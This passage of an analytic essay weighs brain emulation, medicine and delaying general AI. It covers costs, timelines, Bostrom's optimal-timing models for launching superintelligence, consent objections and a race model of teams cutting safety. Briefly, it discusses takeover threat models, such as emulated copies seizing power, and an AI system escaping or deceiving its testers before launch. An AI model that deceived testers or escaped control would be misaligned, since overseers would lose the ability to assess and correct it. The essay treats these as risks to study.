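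Emulation, like medicine, is therefore shorter of money and measurements than of chips. The cost per neuron of a finished connectome has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent small animals, but at that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a good emulation of a fly or a young fish. His optimistic budgets are about $1 billion for a first mouse and tens of billions for a first human, though he says the costs could easily be ten times higher. At the optimistic prices, $7.25 billion, which is one percent of the four companies' planned spending for 2026, would cover the fly and the mouse more than six times over. That money would be hard to spend quickly, though, because fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

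### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or fish could arrive within three to eight years. If it does, his optimistic timeline puts a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, by the Allen Institute, which contributed to the 2025 report, also gives "a few decades".

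An older forecast, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), gives later dates. Sandberg simulated 100,000 histories, with random values for the detail required, the budget, the growth of computing power, and the time needed for scanning and neuroscience. Among the histories where emulation arrived, half had it by 2064 and 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg says that the inputs are largely his own guesses. When he uses a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience becomes the most common bottleneck, coming last in 51% of cases.

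Forecasts based on computer prices have already been wrong once. The 2008 roadmap predicted, on its more optimistic trend, that a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2019. In 2026, at $30,000 a chip, a million dollars buys about 3 × 10¹⁶, a thirtieth of that. The roadmap's more cautious trend put the date at 2042, which still looks possible.

All these dates are later than those many AI researchers give for general AI. Someone who expects general AI within ten years must expect it to come first unless people hold it back. Emulation as an alternative goal thus belongs mainly with the conditional and permanent versions of the proposal. The halt would have to last for decades and exempt emulations, which are hard to tell apart from general AI. If a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 32% chance of lasting 22 years, until 2048. Bringing emulation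 forward by five years would raise the chance that it arrived before the halt collapsed to about 42%. Extra money has some value on these assumptions, but the durability of the halt matters more, since a 2% yearly chance of collapse would give it a 64% chance of lasting the full 22 years.

### What emulation could offer

Emulation offers the person copied the hope of a longer life. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies and "digital immortality" among the reasons to study emulation. An emulation would not get cancer, and if its computer failed, somebody could restore it from a stored copy. Preserved tissue keeps its structure for a long time, so a person who died decades before the technology was ready might still benefit if their brain was preserved well enough soon after death.

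That benefit would come later than the dates above. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many brains to fill the gaps in each. A generic emulation might speak and reason but would not have any particular person's memories. Extending a particular life requires a complete scan of that person's brain and rules accurate enough to keep the person recognisable for years. Small errors in the slow rules could matter a great deal. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all alter mood or memory through slight changes in the chemistry of neurons, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might have permanently altered mood or memory.

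Some benefits would come sooner because they don't require emulating a whole human brain or a particular person. Clinicians could try psychiatric treatments on a model of the relevant circuits before giving them to patients, and neuroscientists could switch any simulated cell on or off and repeat an experiment exactly. These uses are probably the strongest reason for someone who cares mainly about welfare to pay for the early stages.

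The other hope is that emulation would improve safety, because an emulation would inherit human motives. If emulations arrived before general AI, copies of trustworthy people could work on alignment, check each other's results or govern the later transition. Researchers could also study an emulation to learn how a brain produces compassion or restraint. Schons started with roughly this motive but has become less sure of it because AI is advancing so fast.

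Price is a serious difficulty. Schons estimates that a human emulation would need about 20,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an emulated researcher would cost $40,000 an hour, against perhaps $200 for a living one. Running the emulation faster would lower the cost per hour of thought, but speed is limited because the computer has to update every neuron 10,000 times for each simulated second, and the chips have to exchange results before the next update. At five times human speed, an hour of thought would still cost $8,000, and each update would have to finish in 20 millionths of a second. One estimate puts the maximum speed not much higher than that. Early emulations would therefore make sense only for the few jobs that need a particular person whom nobody could hire in the flesh.

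Prices would fall over time, and a group that could build cheap emulations during a long halt might get far more from them, but it might not be able to trust them. Their motives would at least be human and familiar, while those of a new kind of AI might be hard to detect. However, people sometimes abuse power when they get it, and no one has yet lived as software that can copy itself, so emulations could still behave badly.

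### The spillover argument

Partial progress in emulation research may help AI developers more than it helps emulation. One forum essay argues that an emulation needs many things, including the brain's wiring, the electrical behaviour of many types of cell, the ways synapses change and the effects of hormones, and that an emulated person could go wrong if any of them were missing. An AI developer needs only one working part, such as a better rule for learning. The essay concludes that emulation research does harm until it is almost complete, and that most projects will stop before then.

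Supporters of emulation themselves provide evidence for this. Sandberg and Bostrom count brain-inspired AI built from partial results among the benefits of the work. Schons describes emulations as tools for finding nature's computational solutions and applying them elsewhere.

One reply is that emulation doesn't require the kind of understanding that AI developers want. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, a team could copy all the parts of a brain without learning how they produce intelligence. But the present plan weakens this reply, because nobody can record a whole human brain and researchers mean to fill the gaps by training models on the data they have. This could yield a capable system that is part brain emulation and part ordinary machine learning, with less of the human character that made emulation attractive.

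A commenter on the essay gave a better reply, which was to choose the research more carefully. The commenter argued that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns by much the same method throughout, and that small studies have already revealed most of what a large project to map its wiring would show. Human drives such as loneliness and kindness, the commenter said, come from a few thousand groups of cells deeper in the brain. Laboratories characterise about ten of these groups each year, so studying them all would take centuries. A connectome of the whole brain would show which groups to study first, and would help people who want to give an AI decent motives more than people who want to make it cleverer. The essay's author was doubtful, partly because funders have often paid for supposedly safe research that turned out to speed up AI.

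The extent to which emulation research would speed up general AI is also disputed. A rough calculation, made with an AI model's help, suggests that spending $100 million on emulation would bring general AI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience now contributes little to AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $7.25 billion would bring it forward by about ten weeks. That seems a small drawback for a real chance of emulation, but it probably underestimates the effect. A programme large enough to succeed would have to make discoveries that a $100 million programme would not, and those discoveries are the most likely to be useful to AI developers. A ban on general AI would limit the damage only if it also covered AI built from knowledge of the brain.

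### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argues in *Superintelligence* that developing emulation first would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one. Society would have to survive the disruption that emulations could cause as copyable workers and soldiers, and later it would probably have to survive the arrival of general AI.

The obvious reply is that the first transition might make the second much safer. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if general AI comes first, *e* the chance that the arrival of emulations causes one, and *s* the chance that general AI causes one afterwards. Emulation first is then safer when

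(1 − *e*)(1 − *s*) > 1 − *r*.

If *r* is 20% and *e* is 5%, *s* has to be below about 16%, so emulations would need to remove only about a fifth of the danger from AI. If *e* is 15%, *s* has to be below about 6%, and they would need to remove about 70% of it. If *e* is 20% or more, emulations could not make up for their own risk even by removing all the danger from AI. The argument for emulation is therefore strongest for people who are very worried about AI but not very worried about emulations.

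Spillover makes the condition stricter, because the money may produce no emulation. Suppose *e* is 5% and *s* is 10%. Emulation first then gives an 85.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 80% for AI first, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. If the programme has only a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is 1.65 points. The programme is worth attempting only if failure, which is 70% likely, adds less than about 2.4 points to the danger from AI. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly small spillover could cancel the benefit of a project that will probably fail.

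Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who have both worked on AI risk, reject the idea that a permanent ban on general AI would prevent a second transition, because they think a world of emulations would not be stable. Competition between owners could make it unstable. An owner who copied only the most productive workers, ran them faster and edited out their wish for holidays would earn more than an owner who did none of this. The emulations would include AI researchers, who could be copied too. A thousand of them at five times human speed would do 5,000 years of research in a year, and they might soon overcome whatever had made general AI difficult for people.

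At $40,000 an hour each, a thousand emulated researchers would cost $40 million an hour, so the world would not change overnight. But the price would limit the pace of change only if hardware were the last requirement to be met. In Sandberg's model, a million dollars buys at most one emulation when hardware comes last. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, chips have become cheaper in the meantime, and the same sum may buy thousands of emulations at once, or billions in extreme cases. The 2025 report's finding that data are now the main obstacle suggests that the second scenario is more likely. A long halt on general AI would also make it more likely if chip factories kept expanding, since this would create a compute overhang, with spare computing power available once emulation became possible.

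Stability would depend on whether emulated and living people could agree on limits and keep to them. Copies of one person share that person's values and memories, so they might trust each other more than strangers do. This trust could make agreements easier, or help a single person's copies to take over. Emulation projects would also face the same pressure from rivals as AI projects, and might test too little as a result.

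### How people might treat emulations

An emulation of a person might be able to suffer, and it would have very little protection. The philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad warn that people could copy such minds, alter them or make them suffer. An owner could run a thousand copies of a worker, give them all the same unpleasant task and delete them afterward. If a copy objected, the owner could restore it to its state before the objection and reword the request.

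Developers could harm emulations unintentionally while building them. The first emulations will have faults, and developers would naturally look for them by running the program, watching it fail, changing something and running it again. If the program is a mind, each failed run might put it through a few minutes of confusion or terror. Tests on emulated mice would raise the same worry on a smaller scale. Later, engineers who wanted a version that needed less computing power might train a simpler network to imitate the emulation, which could mean running the original through years of experience just to collect examples.

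Few people can be confident that software can't feel anything and that emulations therefore wouldn't suffer. Those who hope to live on as emulations can't use this argument at all, because they need the copy to be conscious. The worry about suffering also applies to general AI, but it is stronger for emulations because an emulation would reproduce, as closely as possible, the causes of experience in a creature that certainly had experiences.

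Rules could prevent some of the harm. A law could give emulations the rights of persons, forbid anyone to run one without its consent, or require researchers to show that an emulated fly or mouse behaves normally before they attempt a human. Giving an emulation decent living conditions would take almost no computing power compared with running the emulation itself. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an emulated human might find a crude virtual world confining, but they estimate that a convincing one needs only several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a single AI chip can do at full speed.

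Consent is harder to arrange. A volunteer can agree to the scan, and the copy will remember agreeing, but the copy may change its mind on waking. By then the volunteer will usually be dead. An inspector would also struggle to know what was happening inside a private data centre where someone was secretly running copies.

This objection partly undermines the argument about motives. Emulations look safer than other AI systems because they keep human motives, but anyone who owns the software can change those motives when they no longer suit the owner. A law strong enough to stop owners from editing emulations would protect the emulations and everyone else.

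### Whether the copy is the person who wanted to survive

Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so a person who pays for a scan in the hope of living longer may get nothing from it if the emulation is somebody else. The emulation would wake up with the person's memories and sincerely say that the procedure had worked, but it would say so whether or not the original person had survived.

The problem is harder if there can be several copies. If a company runs two emulations from the same scan, they start out alike but then lead different lives, so they are two people. Both have an equal claim to be the original person, but one person can't be identical to two. If the original person would not survive as both, it seems odd that the same person would survive as one merely because the company left the other switched off.

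Some philosophers, most famously Derek Parfit, reply that identity is not what matters in survival. They think people should care whether someone in the future has their memories, plans and character, connected to them in the right way. On this view, two copies would be at least as good as one. A person of 70 shares few experiences and opinions with the child of seven but still counts that child as an earlier self, which gives the view some support. Others think survival requires the same living brain, and would regard an emulation as a very good record of someone who has died.

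Gradual replacement might persuade a few of them. If surgeons could swap a person's neurons for artificial ones over several years while the person stayed awake, there would be no clear moment of death. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss the idea in an appendix. No one knows how to do it, and it would be much harder than scanning a preserved brain.

Accuracy matters even to those who accept Parfit's view. An emulation will drift away from what the original would have done, because brains are noisy and small differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept such drift as long as it stays within the range the original might have shown by chance. An error in the rules for learning could push it outside that range over months or years, and people who knew the original might be the first to notice. The emulation could still be a success for neuroscience and comfort a grieving family, but it might not provide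 the extra years of life the person had paid for. For anyone who thinks survival requires the original brain, even a more accurate copy would not extend their life, so they would do better to put the money into medicine if they want to live longer.

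## The lives lost by waiting for general AI

Medicine and emulation both seem likely to progress slowly without general AI, and many people who are old or ill today will die before either can help them. If general AI would cure their diseases sooner, their deaths are part of the harm done by holding it back.

A 2023 forum essay on the costs of caution describes the lives that could be lost by waiting, although its author wants developers to slow down. About 150,000 people die every day, and the author thinks that advanced enough medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families bury a child under five every year. The world has only tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, so every field has dozens of useful problems that nobody is working on. AI systems that could do this research might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers,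 each better than any human. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such systems arriving.

The author was answering a critic of a proposed moratorium, who had asked its supporters to consider terminally ill people who don't have time to wait for it to end. The author's own grandparents are in their nineties, and faster AI progress may be their best chance of living more than a few more years. The author still favours going slower, because humanity could not recover from the worst outcome and the risk of it seems too high at the present pace. The author is optimistic that people could learn to build such systems safely if they had a lot more time. This argument supports the conditional version of the proposal, which would delay the cures but not prevent them. One commenter had thought about the question while his wife was dying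 and had come to the same view.

### What a small delay costs

Suppose that general AI will end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrives, and that cutting its funding by 1% slows its development by 1%. Each year of development would then take 3.65 days longer, and about 550,000 people would die in those days. By comparison, redirecting 1% of the four largest technology companies' planned spending would save between 360,000 and 725,000 lives a year, based on the earlier estimates of $10,000 to $20,000 per life.

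The two sides are close even though the assumptions strongly favour general AI. General AI might fail or take years to reach patients, and the last 1% of spending probably speeds it up by less than 1%. The lives lost by waiting are therefore a weak objection to the partial version of the proposal, if the money goes to something as effective as malaria prevention.

The objection is much stronger against a halt. On the same assumption about cures, stopping for a year would lead to about 55 million deaths, far more than any use of the money could prevent. That is about 0.7% of the 8.2 billion people alive, so a year's halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to save more of the people now living than it lost.

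### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026) works out this tradeoff in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to dangerous heart surgery for someone whose disease will otherwise be fatal. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some writers make, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. He adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people whose existence depends on our choices, for later work.

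His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07%, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

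(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33%.

The general formula allows life to become better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching when

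*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life afterwards is twice as good, the threshold rises from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case. In the 1,400-year case it rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra years already account for nearly all of the value.

The model also gives the longer life to everyone. Several forum readers doubted this, since many people today die of preventable diseases. If only one person in ten received the treatment and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77%. Unequal access therefore matters, but 1,400 years is so long that even a one-in-ten chance of it can outweigh a very high risk.

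### How long to wait

A launch can also come later, after researchers have made the technology safer. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and safety research removes a fixed fraction *g* of what remains each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the calculated delay is negative, the best delay is zero. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. While the risk from AI is high, a year of research removes enough of it to justify waiting. Later, less risk is left to remove, and ordinary deaths outweigh the gains from research. If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, the two effects balance when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If they remove half of it each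 year, the effects balance at about 3%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

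Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate speed. Fast research would soon remove the danger, while very slow research would achieve little before most people now alive had died. Never launching is best only in an extreme case, such as a 99% risk that research cannot reduce.

Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements. The first is a discount rate of 3%, which makes a year of life count for less the further away it is. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 are worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, discounting alone lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44%. The second is to treat life after a successful launch as twice as good. The third is risk aversion. Bostrom takes the value of a life of *n* discounted, quality-adjusted years to be proportional to *n*^0.74, so doubling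 its length adds only 67% to its value. Someone with these preferences would, like most people, refuse a coin flip between a doubled life and immediate death.

The table shows the best delay when researchers remove 10% of the risk each year.

| Starting risk | Life-years only | With discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
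| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years | 13.2 years | 14.4 years |

The refinements change the delays by a few years at most, and launch remains very dangerous. In the risk-averse model with 10% progress, launching at the best time still carries a risk of 18–22% if the starting risk was 20% or more.

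The model probably exaggerates how many lives would be lost in a short wait. Bostrom gives the daily death toll as 170,000, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The model's constant 2.5% yearly chance of death is more than three times as high. It gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it places too many deaths early, since most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. With a 1% yearly chance of death, which is closer to the actual rate for people now alive over the next 15 or 20 years, the best delay for a 50% starting risk and 10% progress would be about 17 years instead of 9.4.

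### When to pause

Safety research may also progress unevenly. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. Under one set of assumptions, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months, while about 3% of people die at the model's assumed death rate.

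A short pause at that stage is therefore worth more than a longer one beforehand. If general AI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. If the decision-maker could also shorten the five years, it would be best to skip them and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards general AI, then being ready to stop before using it widely.

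This is a problem for people who want to redirect compute now, because taking chips away from general AI would lengthen the stage he wants to shorten. But his advice depends on developers being able to stop once they have the system, and on the system being safe to keep and study. If it could escape or deceive its testers, much of the danger would come before the launch, and the best time to pause would be earlier.

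Bostrom also considers a launch date that depends on safety tests, which is close to the conditional version of the proposal. In his model, a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety that grows stronger with further passes. When general AI is five years away and nobody knows how dangerous it will be, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In other scenarios, good results allow an earlier launch. A halt whose length depends on test results does better in the model than one with a fixed end date, but only if the people in charge act on those results.

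### If medicine could do the same

Bostrom's first model leaves out an option that matters a great deal to supporters of redirection. Everyone who does without superintelligence gets 40 years, as if no other technology could change that. Suppose instead that redirected medicine would give people the same 1,400 years with probability *s*. Doing without superintelligence is then worth 1,400*s* + 40(1 − *s*) years on average, and launching is better only when

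*x* < 0.97 × (1 − *s*).

This threshold follows from Bostrom's figures, though he does not calculate it. It is 87% if *s* is 10%, 49% if *s* is 50%, and just under 10% if *s* is 90%.

The probability *s* must be the chance that an average person now alive benefits, which is lower than the chance that scientists ever succeed. Suppose medicine has a 50% chance of defeating ageing in 20 years. At Bostrom's mortality rate, 39% of people would die before then, so *s* would be about 30% and the threshold about 68%. Extra chips would probably raise *s* very little, because medicine lacks measurements and trials more than it lacks computation.

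Superintelligence might also fail to extend life. Suppose a launch that killed nobody had only a 50% chance of bringing the 1,400 years of life, and medicine had the same chance without superintelligence. Longer life would then not justify any risk of extinction. The argument for launching depends on how much better superintelligence would be than medicine alone at defeating ageing, as well as on how valuable a long life is.

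In a later model, Bostrom argues that effective anti-ageing therapies could make the best launch date considerably later, even if people only expected to have them soon. If everyone knew, for example, that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, roughly as many lives would be lost by waiting 50 years for superintelligence as are lost by waiting less than ten years now, and researchers would have the full 50 years to make it safe.

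However, he thinks a quick fall in mortality is unlikely, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach patients around the world. If death rates change suddenly around the time general AI becomes possible, he expects them to rise, perhaps because weaker AI systems have helped someone make a biological weapon or start a war. A breakthrough against ageing is more plausible if general AI is still several decades away.

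*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives figures for an extreme case in which mortality drops to the level of a healthy 20-year-old just as general AI becomes available. If that happens today and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the starting risk is 80%, it grows from 6.3 years to 18, or to almost 34 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. Launching eventually can still be best even if nobody dies in the meantime, because people would otherwise miss out on a better life.

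A forum critic complained that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimates the probability of a medical breakthrough, which he says could change the answer considerably. His main tables in effect set that probability at zero. He agreed in the discussion that progress against ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile for people now alive, but said it has been slow so far. Other critics proposed cryonics, which would play the same role as *s* if future doctors could revive people frozen today. Bostrom replied that present methods might already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them.

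Even medical advances that fall short of defeating ageing would lengthen the best delay. If better health raised average remaining life from 40 years to 50, the best delay with a 50% starting risk and 10% progress would grow from 9.4 years to about 11.2. Redirection and a conditional halt therefore support each other, since people who live longer can wait longer for safe general AI.

### Consent and the 97% figure

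Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, accepts in *Full speed ahead!* that a safe superintelligence would very probably extend lives dramatically, but he objects to the way Bostrom values the gamble. Bostrom's analysis counts how long and how well people live, but most people also want other things, such as a future for humanity after their own deaths. Häggström suspects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth a life of a thousand years, would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

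A defender of Bostrom's calculation could say that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that gives people long lives at a 95% risk of killing everybody. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. The omission is conspicuous given the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon needs the patient's agreement and nobody could opt out of this operation. A majority vote would still leave a losing side, but it could also authorise a delay, so it is equally fair to those who want to hurry and those who want to wait.

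Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström finds this too convenient, since Bostrom chose to publish this part of the analysis first and leave the rest for a future that may never come. On the forum, Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more complicated view and is worth working out separately. This is a fair defence of the calculation, since philosophers often work this way. It is less convincing for the paper's abstract, which compares superintelligence to surgery without saying that the comparison depends on ignoring future generations.

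Another objection concerns the 97% threshold. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. A forum critic pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years would then score the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anybody would find the first launch monstrous, but someone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the second is worse, because the survivors of the first could have descendants.

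Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the killing would create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. The critic answered that the same comparison applies to the later models at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50% and progress is 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%, and few people would agree to kill a third of humanity to give everyone else a very long life.

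Bostrom's point about killing is a good reason not to treat the two deals as equivalent acts. But it doesn't help a developer much, because someone who launches a system with a known 32% chance of killing everyone is also imposing that risk on people who have not agreed to it.

Several readers objected that death is not the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence that obeyed only a few powerful people might let them rule everyone else forever. If a failed launch gave people lives as bad as 1,400 good years would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom, however, notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, so the highest acceptable chance of misalignment could be greater than the highest acceptable chance of extinction. This is true only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

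### Future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had taken the impersonal view and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological development by more than ten million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose about 1% of that time, which is the same as the average loss from an extra percentage point of risk. The deaths of everyone now alive would matter, but they would be a tiny part of the total at stake. As Häggström recalls, Bostrom also wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

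Forum critics thought the 2026 paper assumed its conclusion by leaving these people out. One compared the person-affecting view to that of someone who would kill anybody to live longer. That comparison is unfair, because a person-affecting altruist cares about eight billion people. The critic's better point was that existing people care about what happens after they die. They plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries.

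Bostrom replied that governments don't follow either view consistently, but that they act more as if they were trying to benefit present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive today, and they leave their successors large debts. Another reader cited falling birth rates as evidence that people care little about having descendants. These facts show that concern for the future is limited, but even limited concern changes the result.

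One critic suggested testing this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% each year, Bostrom's formula then implies that they would accept a wait of up to about 20 years before launch, instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths matter little in deciding when to launch superintelligence. The main reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021) weighs that danger against the danger of superintelligence in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If other dangers have a yearly chance *h* of causing extinction, humanity is most likely to survive by launching when the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *r* is the yearly rate at which that risk falls. If the launch risk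 falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 1% when *h* is 0.1%, and 4.5% when *h* is 0.5%. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that it would be rational for selfish people who wanted to survive to accept more.

The table compares the verdicts for a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year.

| Aim | Delay | Risk at launch |
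|---|---|---|
| The most years of life for people now alive | 9.4 years | 19% |
| The same, after giving up 10% of those years for future generations | About 20 years | 6% |
| The best chance of human survival, if *h* is 0.1% | About 38 years | 1% |

None of these aims supports a permanent ban while research keeps making superintelligence safer. Even on the impersonal view, a ban would leave humanity exposed to its other dangers forever. The moral disagreement is about whether a conditional halt should last one decade or four, and how safe superintelligence must be before the halt ends. People who think research cannot reduce the danger disagree with Bostrom about the facts instead.

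### Who gains from haste

The best launch date for someone alive today depends on how long they can expect to live without superintelligence. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with five years left does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left does best by waiting about 13 years, until the risk is 13%. An immediate launch would give both people a 50% chance of dying at once, but the younger one would lose far more years of life and has a good chance of surviving until a safer launch.

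Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain from launching general AI sooner, while people who are young, healthy and comfortable gain from delay. The poor gain partly because their present lives are worse, so they have less to lose. He also thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. He therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would mean launching sooner.

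Age complicates the argument. If a person who dies at 30 is worse off than one who dies at 85, fairness might favour the young. Some people also think that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. On that view, an early launch would risk the full lives of the young for little benefit to the old, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom answers that extra years seem worth little at 80 because people that age are often ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 or over evidently valued their time even while ill. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

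Concern for family doesn't settle the matter either. An old woman may prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want to hurry for her sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

His argument about the poor is less convincing than the one about the old. Someone dying of old age has no treatment, so a faster launch of general AI may be the only hope. But a small share of the money now going to general AI could protect a poor child from malaria this year. That protection wouldn't depend on the child surviving a launch, or on new cures reaching a village that existing cures have never reached.

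## Whether restraint survives competition

Bostrom's calculations assume that somebody can decide when to launch a superintelligence. But several companies and at least two governments want general AI, and none of them controls the others. A firm that used its chips for medicine instead might let a rival build it first, and a country that did so might find itself at the rival's mercy.

### What the competitors hope to win

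Aguirre argues that the commercial motive for building general AI is that it could replace workers one for one. He says a company will pay thousands of dollars a year to do without an employee, but not for software that makes the employee more productive. Labour costs make up a substantial share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. If that share were half, and AI companies captured a twentieth of it, they would earn $2.5 trillion a year, more than three times what the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. A general system also lets its owner try every industry at once, while the maker of a medical model has to choose one industry.

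Governments mostly talk about economic and scientific leadership. Aguirre thinks that military and intelligence leaders also see general AI as a revolution in warfare, and fear that the first country to have it could gain an irreversible advantage. A US commission on relations with China recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI, although Aguirre found little justification for this in its report. In its publications, Anthropic argues on political grounds that democracies must lead in AI, because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it.

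Companies can use this national argument to resist regulation. Aguirre's example is Meta, which argued that America must cement its technological lead. Meta also argued that it should openly release its most powerful models, even though this would give them to America's rivals too.

Aguirre believes that competitors would not get much of what they hope to gain by building superintelligence first, because whoever built it would be unable to control it. If he is right, winning the race is worth little more than losing it. But competitors act on what they expect to gain, so his argument can slow the race only if they believe it.

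### A model of teams that cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety a competitor would give up to win. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

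A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. It also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

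*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The result changes when every team knows how capable the others are. The strongest team then always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it chooses. If it is ahead of the second team by Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, because with any more safety the second team would gain by reducing its own safety to overtake it. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.2 therefore allows a safety level of only 20%.

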